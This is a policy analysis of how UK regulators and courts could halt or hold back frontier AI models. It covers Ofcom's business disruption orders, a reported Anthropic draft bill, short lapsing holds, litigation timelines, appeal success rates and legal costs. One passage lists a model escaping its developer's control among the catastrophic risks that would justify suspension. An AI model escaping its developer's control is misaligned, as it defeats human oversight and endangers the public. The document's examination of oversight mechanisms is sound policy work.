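Ofcom can fine a service or order it to change without going to court, but it needs a court order to make other companies stop dealing with the service. Sections 144 to 148 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, under the heading "business disruption measures", provide for two main kinds of order. A service restriction order applies to companies that help a service operate, such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines, whether or not they are in the UK. An access restriction order applies to internet providers and app stores, and can block the service for most British users.

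To get a service restriction order, Ofcom must satisfy the judge that:

- The service has broken a duty that Ofcom can enforce, and is still breaking it.
- The service has disobeyed a confirmation decision, would probably disobey one, or poses such a risk that Ofcom should not have to wait for one.
- The company that would have to obey the order really does provide a supporting service.
- The order is an appropriate way to prevent harm to people in the UK, and is proportionate to the risk.

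A separate ground covers services that ignore a notice about terrorism or child abuse content. In every case the judge must consider the rights of those affected, including the service's users. For an access restriction order, Ofcom must also show that a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably not be enough.

Ofcom can ask for an interim version of either order if a breach is likely and the risk is too serious to wait for proof. An interim service restriction order ends on the date the court sets, or earlier if the court grants or refuses the full order. The court can also make an order without first notifying the service if it is satisfied that this is appropriate.

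Ofcom does not appear to have applied for any of these orders yet. According to Linklaters, it threatened 4chan with one, and on 13 May 2026 it announced that it was preparing an application against a suicide forum it had fined £950,000. On 9 April 2025 it had opened an investigation into what seems to be the same forum (Taylor Wessing, 2025). By July the forum had blocked most UK users. Ofcom then said it could take no further legal action, although people could still reach the site through a VPN, which hides a user's location (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*).

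More than 13 months therefore passed before Ofcom was ready to apply. Ofcom spent that time on its own investigation and fine, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly a judge would act. The threat of an order may have persuaded the forum to block British users, but other pressures could have too.

These powers would need changes to suit frontier models. An order against cloud companies and app stores could cut off a model that runs on rented servers, but would do little to stop people using weights they had already downloaded. Ofcom must also show an actual or likely breach, but a developer could follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model. A statute that copied section 144 would therefore need to make it a breach to release a model without adequate safeguards.

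### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposal would require a court order to stop the developer itself. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text with an empty findings section, blanks where penalties should be, and no mention of Anthropic. But the company has confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026).

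Under the draft, the US Department of Commerce could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Rijo reports that the first suspension would last 45 days.

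Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check the model. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. This would be harder for a regulator than a merits appeal to the CAT, which starts from the regulator's decision.

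The evidence might also be thin. Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the developer could pay them, and they would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the court would already have considered that danger when deciding whether the risk met the threshold, but could still lead a judge to refuse an order in a close case.

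Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make a court order harder to get, because it would stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that, according to The News International, lets the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied publicly, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his answer in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used" when it is needed. The thresholds came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to revise the wording on state laws but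 offered only further discussion on blocking models.

Cimino compared the court procedure to American workplace safety law. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, explains that under that law the government asks a court to stop an imminent danger and can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. British law gives the power to stop the danger directly to the inspector, as in the Chevron case. A UK minister who wanted to treat dangerous models like dangerous workplaces would therefore not need a court order first.

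Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. The US government had already done roughly this in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company blocked access for all users on 12 June. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the government gave no public explanation. Access returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

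Both sides can cite the episode. The government stopped two models very quickly, and no judge had to approve its reasons. Mowshowitz thinks the improvised shutdown damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

Anthropic's draft might not prevent another such shutdown. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, but The News International reports that it would bar every other agency from suspending a model. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the final text makes an exception for export controls.

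### Could a judge act quickly enough?

Getting a court order first need not be slow. The High Court has a duty judge available at night and at weekends, who can make an urgent order after hearing only one side. In that case, the applicant must disclose the points the absent side would have made. An AI regulator would have to tell the judge if, for example, one of its own testers disagreed with the results. This duty gives the developer some protection, even if the judge spends only an hour on the case.

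How quickly a court can rule depends much more on what the judge has to decide. Under the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011, the Home Secretary normally needs a court's permission before restricting where a suspect can live or travel. At that stage, the judge asks only whether the Home Secretary's decision is "obviously flawed", and a fuller review follows later. In an urgent case, the Home Secretary can impose the restrictions first but must refer them to the court immediately, and the court must begin considering them within seven days.

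A judge could answer that question about a model overnight. It would be much harder to decide overnight, without deferring to anyone, whether a model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A judge who was unsure would have to refuse the order, because the regulator would bear the burden of proof. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a £10 billion disaster, the damage would be far above Anthropic's threshold, but the developer would say that a 1% chance was not an imminent risk.

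### A short hold that lapses

Parliament could instead let the regulator impose a short hold that lapses unless a court extends it. The Food Safety Act 1990 already works in a similar way. An officer who finds an imminent risk to health can close a restaurant on the spot, but the closure ends after three days unless the council applies to a magistrates' court. If the court finds that there was no such risk at the time of the closure, the council must compensate the owner.

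The first hold on a model could last 14 days. The regulator could impose it immediately in an emergency, but would then have to go to court to justify a longer one. If nobody went to court, the model could go on sale on day 15, whereas under an ordinary 90-day hold it would stay off the market for the full 90 days.

In this invented comparison, the regulator is ready to act on 20 February, the developer plans to launch on 1 March, and a court needs three weeks to hear both sides and rule. Under the designs that need court approval, the regulator applies on 20 February and the judge rules on the morning of 13 March. As in the earlier example, the developer would lose £60 million over 90 days. The expected public harm from early release is £20 million if the developer sells access and £100 million if it publishes the weights. The table assumes that lost sales, and the harm from selling access,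 build up evenly over the 90 days.

| | Regulator imposes 90 days | Court order first | Regulator imposes 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must go to court | The developer | The regulator | The regulator |
| The model from 1 to 12 March | Off the market | On sale | Off the market |
| The judge's question on 13 March | None, unless the developer has sued | Whether to impose a hold | Whether to extend the hold to 29 May |
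| Developer's lost sales if the hold was unjustified | Up to £60 million | None | £8 million |
| Expected harm from release before the ruling, if the developer sells access | None | About £2.7 million | None |
| Expected harm from release before the ruling, if it publishes the weights | None | Up to £100 million | None |

Waiting for the court looks tolerable on these figures if the model stays on the developer's servers. The public bears an expected £2.7 million of harm, and the developer avoids £8 million of lost sales if a hold would have been unjustified. But if the developer publishes the weights on 1 March, the judge's order on 13 March would come too late. The regulator could avoid this only by getting an interim order in February, probably without warning the developer.

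If Parliament also copied Anthropic's 45-day limit, an order made on 13 March would expire at the end of 26 April, so the regulator would have to return to court to keep the model off the market until 29 May.

The 14-day hold works in the table because the court rules with a day to spare. If the court needed four weeks, the hold would lapse and the developer could publish the weights before the judge ruled. Food law avoids this problem by keeping the restaurant closed until the court rules, provided the council applied in time. The same rule would protect the public from a dangerous model, but a busy court could extend the 14 days to 60. A sensible compromise would let a judge add a week at a time, after a short hearing, if the parties needed longer to prepare. The judge might also need the extra time to arrange a closed hearing if the regulator relied on intelligence.

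A fixed deadline could reward a developer for being uncooperative. The developer in the example withheld some of its test data in January, and the regulator might need that data to justify an extension. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, investigators can stop a suspicious bank transaction for 31 days, and a judge can then extend the freeze by up to 31 days at a time if the investigators are working diligently and need longer. An AI statute could likewise let a judge extend a hold if the developer has not answered the regulator's questions. It would also have to stop the regulator from imposing a new 14-day hold on the same evidence each time one expires.

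The judge would still need a test for extending a hold. If the test was whether the regulator's decision was obviously flawed, the judge would probably extend most holds. A full hearing with rival experts would protect the developer better but would rarely fit into 14 days. The judge could ask whether the regulator had reasonable grounds to believe that the model posed a real risk of serious harm, and leave the disputed science to a later appeal. If the judge found no such grounds, a rule like the one in food law could entitle the developer to compensation for the sales it had lost, which would be £8 million in the example.

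## How long would a challenge take compared with the life of a model?

A judge can decide within days whether to suspend or extend a hold, but a full ruling on whether the hold was lawful usually takes months. In the fastest of the recent online safety cases, the High Court ruled about three months after the claim began, which is roughly the full length of the hypothetical 90-day hold.

### Calendars from real cases

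That fastest case was Wikimedia's. Ministers made the regulations on 26 February 2025, and the Wikimedia Foundation announced its challenge on 8 May. Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom*, a policy tracker, gives 20 May as the filing date. But a witness statement mentioned in the High Court's June order, *Wikimedia Foundation -v- Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), has the same date, so the claim may have started earlier. The court heard the case on 22 and 23 July and gave judgment on 11 August, 83 to 95 days after the claim began.

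The information notices case was slower. Ofcom sent the notices in February 2026, the hearing began on 5 October (Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*), and the companies lost on 30 October. Meta's case about fees and fines has taken longer still. Meta filed the claim in 2025 and got permission on 6 March 2026, but was still waiting for a ruling in early December.

The Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) usually decides challenges to merger decisions in about six months. Its merits appeals under the Competition Act take much longer.

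| Challenge | Standard | Decision | Ruling | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikimedia, online safety thresholds | Judicial review | 26 February 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 166 days |
| Meta, TikTok and X, information notices | Judicial review | February 2026 | 30 October 2026 | About 8 months |
| Spreadex, merger of betting firms | Judicial review principles | 19 September 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 181 days |
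| Meta, purchase of Giphy | Judicial review principles | 30 November 2021 | 14 June 2022 | 196 days |
| Ping, ban on selling golf clubs online | Merits | 24 August 2017 | 7 September 2018 | 12 months |
| Royal Mail, prices for a rival | Merits | 14 August 2018 | 12 November 2019 | 15 months |
| Compare the Market, insurance contracts | Merits | 19 November 2020 | 8 August 2022 | 21 months |
| Makers of a thyroid drug, prices | Merits | 29 July 2021 | 8 August 2023 | 24 months |
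| Pfizer and Flynn, second decision | Merits | 21 July 2022 | 20 November 2024 | 28 months |

The last five are a selection, but there are few recent appeals to choose from. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/2026* (2026), companies brought six appeals under section 46 of the Competition Act in 2022/23, two in 2023/24 and none in the two years since. Any estimate of how long a merits appeal would take today therefore relies on fairly old cases.

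Official figures for judicial review are more plentiful. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives averages for claims lodged in 2025 of 90 days to a decision on permission and 148 days to a final decision. Both are probably too low, because the slowest cases were still waiting when the ministry published the figures in March 2026. By then, the courts had heard only 100 of the 360 cases that qualified for a full hearing.

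The more recent figures have the same problem. *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (Smulian, 2026) reports an average of 39 days to a permission decision for claims lodged between April and June, but that average covers only the claims that judges had already dealt with. Only two of the 54 cases that qualified for a full hearing had received one. There were 1,300 new claims in those three months, so the queue may well be getting longer.

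### Where the time goes

The procedural steps alone take up much of a 90-day hold. A public body normally has 21 days to respond to a claim for judicial review and, if the court grants permission, another 35 days to file its full defence and evidence. That makes 56 days, not counting time spent waiting for a judge.

Other parties can lengthen a challenge by asking to join it. In Meta's fees case, the High Court gave outsiders until 4 June to ask, gave Meta and Ofcom two weeks to respond, and set aside 25 June for any dispute about who could take part. Business customers, rival developers and safety groups would probably ask to join a case about a hold on a popular model.

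The CAT has no permission stage, but the expert evidence in a merits appeal takes much longer to prepare and hear. The CAT can avoid most of this work when it applies judicial review principles. In September 2025, for example, it refused to let the New Lottery Company use a draft expert report on alleged errors in the economic analysis behind a Gambling Commission decision.

Long hearings also tend to produce long judgments, which take time to write. The CAT heard a claim for damages against Apple over 28 days in January and February 2025 and ruled on 23 October, about eight months later. A hold would raise fewer issues than that claim, which covered about 36 million people, but three judges would still have to write a judgment on several days of disputed technical evidence.

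A challenge then needs a courtroom, and the CAT is short of them. It has two, plus a remote one, and it carried 268 cases forward into the current financial year. In 2025 it had to hold hearings in six cases at the Rolls Building, another London court centre. Its president, Kelyn Bacon, expects the shortage to get worse as football appeals arrive, and the tribunal urgently wants more rooms.

A ruling may not end the dispute. The Court of Appeal took 19 months to overturn the CAT's second judgment in the phenytoin case. If the challenger wins and the court sends the decision back, the regulator also needs time to decide again. The CMA took 126 days to do so in the Giphy case. Spreadex's case was also about a second decision. The CMA first ordered it to sell the business in November 2024, so the whole dispute lasted about 16 months.

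An AI regulator should be able to reconsider a hold much faster than the CMA reconsiders a merger, especially if its only mistake was not showing the developer a test report.

### How fast can an urgent case go?

A claimant can ask the court to expedite its case, which means hearing it sooner. The judge may shorten the time for filing evidence, and can hear the arguments on permission and the full case together in a "rolled-up hearing". The claimant has to explain why the case is urgent, and will struggle if it waited weeks before suing.

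Wikimedia got a rolled-up hearing. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Johnson (2025) explained that the claim was urgent because it was in effect holding up part of the online safety regime. The government also did not challenge the evidence of Wikimedia's two witnesses, which must have helped. A regulator would be much less likely to accept a developer's evidence that its model was safe.

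Judges sometimes speed up a case without being asked. In Meta's fees case, Mr Justice Chamberlain suggested the earlier hearing date, which saved six weeks. But the court had still not given judgment more than seven weeks after the October hearing.

Courts can go much faster. In 2023 the UK's Covid-19 inquiry demanded a former prime minister's unredacted WhatsApp messages, and the Cabinet Office went to court on 1 June to challenge the demand. The High Court heard the case on 30 June and ruled for the inquiry on 6 July, 35 days after the claim. The courts took even less time in 2019 over the suspension of Parliament. The Queen approved it on 28 August, on the Prime Minister's advice, and by 24 September the case had gone through two levels of court and the Supreme Court had ruled the suspension unlawful.

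Both cases were mainly about law, and the judges did not have to resolve scientific disagreements. A developer's complaint that the regulator never disclosed its February test results could go nearly as fast, but a dispute about the design of the tests would need much more evidence.

The CAT can also act quickly. The CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard on 26 April 2023. Microsoft challenged the decision on 24 May, and the CAT listed the hearing for 28 July, although the CMA wanted more time to prepare. The hearing never took place, because Microsoft restructured the deal and the CMA approved the new version in October. Even on this unusually quick timetable, the hearing would have started 93 days after the CMA's decision.

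Even the CAT's fast-track procedure for simple private claims allows up to six months before the main hearing. In July 2025 the tribunal refused to put a dispute about Porsche spare parts on that track, although it accepted that the case needed to move quickly.

### How quickly do developers replace their models?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, at intervals of 97 and 29 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by October AISI's comparison of models included a successor, Mythos 5.1.

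A replaced model still has value, because developers often keep selling older models for months and many business customers are slow to switch after building products around a particular version. But a model may be its developer's best, and able to attract the most attention and the highest price, for only two or three months, so a 90-day hold could take up that whole period.

Fast replacement also causes a problem for the regulator. By the time a court rules on a hold, the developer may want to release a newer model that the February tests didn't cover. The regulator would then need new tests and perhaps a new hold, which the developer might have to challenge separately.

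### When would the developer get its ruling?

In the invented example, the developer hears about the hold on 20 February and files its challenge on 27 February. The hold ends on 29 May. The table applies the pace of real cases to each route, counting from the filing date for judicial reviews and from the decision under challenge for tribunal cases.

| Route | Pace | Ruling | What is left of the hold |
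| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judicial review, extremely urgent | Covid-19 inquiry, 35 days | 3 April | Eight weeks |
| Judicial review, expedited | Wikimedia, 83 to 95 days | 21 May to 2 June | Eight days at most |
| Judicial review, ordinary | Average for 2025 claims, 148 days | 25 July | Nothing |
| CAT, judicial review principles | Spreadex, 181 days | 20 August | Nothing |
| CAT, merits | Ping, 379 days | 6 March the next year | Nothing |
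| Upper Tribunal | TikTok's data protection appeal, 389 days | 16 March the next year | Nothing |
| CAT, merits | Pfizer and Flynn, 28 months | June, two years later | Nothing |

The Upper Tribunal row probably overstates how long a challenge to a hold would take. It comes from an appeal about a fine, which was less urgent, and the Upper Tribunal could expedite a challenge to a hold. The CAT would no doubt try to hear one faster than it heard Ping's appeal, but it would have to cut its usual time for a merits appeal by at least three quarters to rule before the hold ended.

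The developer loses £60 million over the 90 days, or about £670,000 a day, so even a small difference in timing could matter. If it won on 3 April and could launch the next day, it would save about £37 million of that. If it won on 21 May, it would save about £5 million, or possibly nothing if the regulator corrected a procedural mistake and imposed the hold again within a week.

### Challenging a hold that has ended

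If the hold expires before the hearing, the regulator may ask the court to dismiss the claim as academic, meaning its result would no longer make a practical difference to the parties. Courts have limited time, and judges prefer to use it to decide real disputes.

Courts can still hear an academic claim in public law if there is a good reason. In 1999 the House of Lords declined to hear an appeal by Salem, an asylum seeker who had lost his benefits but had since been recognised as a refugee. The Lords said a court might hear such a case if, for example, it raises a separate question about what a statute means, the judges can answer that question without examining the facts in detail, and many similar cases exist or are likely.

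The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in the 2020 challenge to the lockdown rules. The government had already repealed the rules, but the court agreed to decide whether ministers had the power to make them, because the question was important and could come up again. It ruled that they did, and refused to consider most of the other arguments.

A developer could therefore probably get a late ruling on whether the Act covers models trained abroad, or whether the regulator must disclose its tests before imposing a hold, because both questions would matter for every later model. It would be much less likely to get one on whether the February tests were sound, because that would depend on detailed facts about one model that the developer may have replaced.

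A claim is not academic if the expired hold still has consequences, for example if the developer faces a fine for breaching it or is seeking damages under the Human Rights Act. A right to compensation like the one in food law would also stop a claim from becoming academic, because a court would have to decide who should bear the loss.

Suing early to avoid this problem is also risky. Wikimedia's human rights arguments failed because they were premature. A developer that sued in January over a hold it expected in February could fail for the same reason, and the 90 days would be running by the time it had a hold to challenge.

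### Why delay matters less for the fine

The £200 million fine would still matter in two years, because the question of whether to return the money would remain. Even if the developer had replaced the model three times by then, that would not change whether it had withheld its test data in January.

An appeal can take years. More than three years after the Information Commissioner fined TikTok, the tribunals had settled only a preliminary point in its appeal. The Commissioner imposed the £12.7 million fine in April 2023 for breaches that included misusing the data of children under 13. TikTok argued that the fine needed a court's approval first, because its users' videos were artistic expression. The First-tier Tribunal rejected that argument on 4 July 2025 and the Upper Tribunal rejected it on 28 July 2026, according to Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory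 against TikTok* (2026). Barristers from Monckton Chambers acted for the Commissioner.

That delay reflects badly on the system, but its cost is mostly interest. At 5% a year, a two-year appeal over £200 million would cost whoever was without the money about £20 million, and a court or statute can require the loser to pay it. But a developer whose model is kept off the market during an appeal cannot get back the three months in which that model would have been the best available.

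The possibility of refunds also makes a quick judgment less urgent in Meta's case. In May, Ofcom's lawyer told the High Court that Ofcom expected to send its first invoices for online safety fees between July and September, before a judgment was likely. Meta could get refunds if it won, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*, which put Meta's share of the fees at a few tens of millions of pounds a year.

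A slow appeal can still make the ruling on a fine less accurate. Engineers change jobs and forget conversations, and the server logs that might explain the missing data may no longer exist. If the case depended on whether an engineer was telling the truth, the tribunal would do better to hear from him within months, even if it considered the size of the fine much later.

### Would deadlines or a specialist list help?

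Short deadlines for starting a case are common and easy to enforce. On 15 January 2026 the CMA published its decision to block the catering company Aramark's purchase of a rival, Entier. Aramark missed the four-week deadline for a challenge, and in March the CAT refused to extend it (LexisNexis (2026)). These deadlines stop companies from reopening old decisions, but do little to shorten a challenge by a developer that wants to sue on the first day.

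A deadline for the ruling would do more, and there is some evidence that one can work in a technical appeal. In 2021 energy companies appealed to the CMA against price limits set by the regulator, Ofgem. The CMA had six months from granting permission on 31 March and could extend that by one month. It used most of the extension and finished on 28 October. The CMA had far more to decide than an appeal over one hold would involve, but it also had its own economists, and it still took more than twice as long as the hypothetical hold would last.

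The Lords committee objected to time-limited merits appeals on the ground that a deadline does not reduce the work. This objection is even stronger for AI, because the rival experts might need several weeks just to repeat the tests. A deadline would be easier to meet if the court had to decide only whether the regulator had reasonable grounds for the hold.

The best-known specialist list is the Planning Court, which has heard challenges to planning decisions in the High Court since 2014. Its judges know the subject, and its most significant cases have target times. Permission should be decided within three weeks of the public body's deadline to respond, and the full hearing should be held within ten weeks of the deadline for evidence. With the ordinary 21 days for the response and 35 days for the evidence, that allows 147 days before a hearing. If a list for AI cases had the same targets,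 the hearing would therefore come after any 90-day hold had ended.

An AI list would need a timetable designed for holds. Parliament or the court's rule-makers could:

- require the regulator to hand over its test reports and reasons with the hold itself, so that the developer does not spend weeks asking for them
- send every challenge to a hold straight to a rolled-up hearing within 28 days
- let the judges announce the result at once and publish their reasons later.

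The CAT already sometimes announces a decision before publishing its reasons. At a hearing on 12 February 2026 it told Amazon that a claim against the company could continue, and published its reasons on 24 March. The 40 days between those dates would be nearly half of the hypothetical hold.

Under that timetable, a developer that filed on 27 February would get its result by 27 March, with nine weeks of the hold left. The High Court moved at close to this speed in the Covid-19 inquiry case, so the timetable is demanding but realistic for arguments about law and fairness. Nobody has shown that a UK court could hear a full merits appeal about a frontier model in the same time.

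The courts would also need spare judges and rooms. The CAT is already short of space, so if it had to free a courtroom within 28 days whenever a regulator imposed a hold, other cases would have to wait. A few holds a year would probably be manageable. If the regulator started holding back every major release, Parliament would have to pay for more judges or accept that some developers would get their rulings too late to use them.

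## How would the appeal route change what the regulator and developers do?

Companies take few regulatory decisions to court, but an appeal route can also affect decisions that nobody challenges, because both sides think about what a judge might do long before anyone sues. A regulator may drop a case it expects to lose, and a company may accept terms it dislikes if it doesn't expect to win an appeal.

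### How often do UK regulators lose?

Companies that appealed on the merits did well in the early years of the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT). Rodger and Brook, in *Beyond ECN+ Directive*, describe 13 disputes under the Competition Act in which the CAT first ruled between 2001 and 2005. In nine of them it overturned at least part of the regulator's finding, and in three it only cut the fine. One challenge, by the paving company Apex Asphalt, failed completely. They describe these rulings partly to show how closely the CAT examined decisions, so the overall success rate may have been lower.

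They give before and after figures for eight fines.

| Company | Regulator's fine | Fine after the appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argos | £17.28 million | £15 million |
| JJB Sports | £8.373 million | £6.7 million |
| Umbro | £6.641 million | £5.3 million |
| Littlewoods | £5.37 million | £4.5 million |
| Napp | £3.21 million | £2.2 million |
| Manchester United | £1.652 million | £1.5 million |
| Allsports | £1.35 million | £1.42 million |
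| Richard W. Price | £18,000 | £9,000 |

The total fell by 17%, from about £43.9 million to £36.6 million. A similar cut would reduce the £200 million fine in the invented example to about £167 million. An AI regulator could accept that, but it would be harmed much more if the CAT overturned the finding of breach.

Later results have varied. Royal Mail lost its appeal and had to pay £50 million, while the golf club maker Ping got its fine cut from £1.45 million to £1.25 million. Compare the Market persuaded the CAT to set aside the CMA's whole decision, including a £17.9 million fine.

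Companies have had less success against merger decisions, which the CAT reviews on judicial review principles. Ecolab lost in 2020 and Sabre in 2021. The food company Cérélia also lost, after the CMA ordered it to sell the pastry business Jus-Rol. Skadden's *UK Court of Appeal Signals Greater Scrutiny of CMA Merger Decisions* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal rejected all five of Cérélia's grounds of appeal.

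Some challengers have forced the CMA to reconsider its decisions. Meta did so over Giphy, and JD Sports did so in 2020 because the CMA had not properly investigated how the pandemic affected the company's purchase of Footasylum. Spreadex first succeeded without a contested ruling. Bristows' *Spreadex-Sporting Index* explains that the CMA admitted errors in its report and asked the CAT to quash the decision. In all three cases, the CMA reached much the same conclusion the second time.

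We can't judge the quality of the regulators' decisions from these results, because companies challenge only some of them. Suppose a regulator makes 100 decisions, and companies challenge 10 and win five. The regulator loses half the challenges, but 95 of its decisions stand. Regulators also choose which cases to bring. A regulator that brought only cases it was certain to win would never lose, but it might achieve very little.

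The standard of review may also explain less of the difference than it seems to. Oxera's *Are competition appeals taking too long?* (2020) pointed out that the CMA might have lost the first phenytoin appeal even under judicial review, because the CAT had found an error of law.

### Does a demanding appeal make a regulator timid?

Rodger and Brook suggest that the CAT's early rulings may have had a "dampening effect" on enforcement. UK authorities found an abuse of dominance in only six cases in 19 years, and the CMA has tended to pursue blatant but fairly small local cartels. Both facts fit the theory, but there are other explanations. For example, abuse cases are hard to prove, and cartels are much easier to investigate when a member confesses.

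Ofcom's experience suggests that judicial review does not stop a regulator from being cautious either. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Graham Smith (2026) lists complaints from the Act's supporters that Ofcom is slow and risk-averse and reads the law too narrowly. He also quotes Ofcom's explanation to peers that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond before it decides. A judge would check most of those steps in a judicial review, so Ofcom cannot safely skip them.

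Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes of practice before it could enforce them. He also says in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that Ofcom will not take "stupid risk profiles" on key legal cases. That week, Ofcom's head of legal and one other lawyer were in court against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X.

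An AI regulator that expected judicial review would concentrate on disclosing its tests, hearing the developer's reply and recording its reasons. If it expected a merits appeal, it would also want to repeat the tests and find experts who could defend them under cross-examination. If this extra work took three weeks in the invented example, the regulator would impose the hold on 13 March instead of 20 February, and the model would already have been on sale for 12 days. If the developer had published the weights by then, the hold would be almost useless. Delaying the £200 million fine by three weeks would do no comparable harm.

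A regulator worried about an appeal might also impose a 30-day hold when it thought 90 days were necessary, or do nothing. This is most likely when its case rests on a forecast, as it would for almost every hold. Skadden wondered whether closer scrutiny would make the CMA more cautious about mergers whose harm lies in the future, where the evidence is necessarily limited.

One defeat in judicial review can affect a regulator's other cases. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two Ofcom decisions against the broadcaster GB News because Ofcom had misapplied its rule on politicians presenting the news. Ofcom then dropped similar cases and began changing the rule. If an AI regulator lost an argument about the meaning of "frontier model", it might likewise have to reconsider every hold. A tribunal decision rejecting the regulator's February tests would affect only one model.

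Ofcom kept going with another GB News case, in which it fined the channel £100,000 over a 2024 programme where voters questioned the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. According to *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026), the High Court upheld the fine this December, about two years after Ofcom decided on a sanction. A regulator willing to wait can therefore defend a fine successfully, although the delay may weaken the fine's deterrent effect.

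Strong appeal rights may also lead the regulator to act more often. Several challengers in the cases Rodger and Brook studied wanted tougher enforcement. For example, the CAT found that the telecoms regulator had given inadequate reasons for rejecting part of the internet provider Freeserve's complaint about BT. The CAT also set aside a finding that Vodafone had not broken competition law. If safety groups could bring similar appeals, an AI regulator could not avoid litigation by refusing to impose holds.

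Appeal rights might also persuade Parliament to grant a stronger power, as ministers' concession on appeals against digital markets fines helped to answer the companies' objections. A regulator may also act sooner if it knows a tribunal can correct its mistakes, as Lady Black expected safety inspectors to do in the Chevron case. Both arguments are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either. The evidence that merits appeals suppress enforcement is also limited, because nobody knows which cases the competition authorities would otherwise have brought.

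Critics have sometimes exaggerated the burden of a merits appeal. Lord Tyrie claimed that a single appeal often needs a hearing of four weeks or more, but Oxera found only one substantive Competition Appeal Tribunal hearing of more than 20 days, a tobacco case that took 29. A regulator would still have to prepare for months, though, and it might have only a few people who understood the tests.

### The argument over legal costs

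The Upper Tribunal normally orders one side to pay the other's legal costs only if that side has behaved unreasonably. Ofcom wanted a different rule for online safety appeals, under which the winner could recover its costs. The Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Consultation on possible amendments to the Tribunal Procedure (Upper Tribunal) Rules 2008* (2026) set out Ofcom's reasons in February.

Ofcom said that most people who appeal under the usual rule are individuals, while online safety appellants would typically be businesses, some of them global. It expected complex cases with a lot of evidence. If it could not recover its costs even when it won, it would have less money for regulation, and this could have a "chilling effect" on its willingness to take some decisions. It also compared these appeals to judicial review, in which a court can order the loser to pay the winner's costs. The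 committee provisionally agreed to change the rule.

All three organisations that responded (techUK, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Wikimedia Foundation) objected, as did one of the two individuals. In August the Tribunal Procedure Committee summarised their arguments without saying who had made each one. The objectors feared the proposal would deter legitimate challenges, because many regulated services are small businesses or charities. One organisation, presumably Wikimedia, said it had to cover the costs of its own judicial review from charitable donations. Another argument was that companies already fund Ofcom through a levy and so would pay its legal bills anyway.

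The committee then changed its mind and kept the usual rule, because Ofcom can recover its litigation costs through the fees it charges regulated services. This answers Ofcom's complaint about money well, but its complaint about staff time less well. The Supreme Court had considered a similar argument in 2022, when the CMA tried to avoid paying costs after the first phenytoin appeal. The court held that courts should consider any risk of a chilling effect, but that public bodies have no general protection from paying the winner's costs.

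Suppose each side in an appeal against the invented £200 million fine spends £3 million, and the developer has a 40% chance of winning. Under the usual rule, each side pays its own £3 million, win or lose. If the loser paid both sides' costs, the developer would have a 60% chance of paying £6 million, so its expected bill would be £3.6 million and the regulator's would be £2.4 million. The extra £600,000 would matter little to a developer facing a £200 million fine, but a charity might give up a good case because it could not risk a £6 million bill.

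The committee's solution would suit an AI regulator that could charge fees, but only a handful of frontier developers would share the levy, so each would pay a noticeable part of the cost of its rivals' appeals. If the regulator had a fixed budget from the Treasury instead, three such appeals would take £9 million that it could otherwise spend on testing models, which would make Ofcom's fear of a chilling effect much more realistic.

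### When would a developer sue?

Appealing against a large fine is usually worth the money. If the appeal costs £3 million, the developer in the example needs only a 1.5% chance of getting the £200 million fine cancelled to break even. The value of challenging the hold depends much more on timing. A win on 3 April would save about £37 million in sales, so an 8% chance would justify the cost. A win on 21 May would save only about £5 million, so the developer would need a 60% chance.

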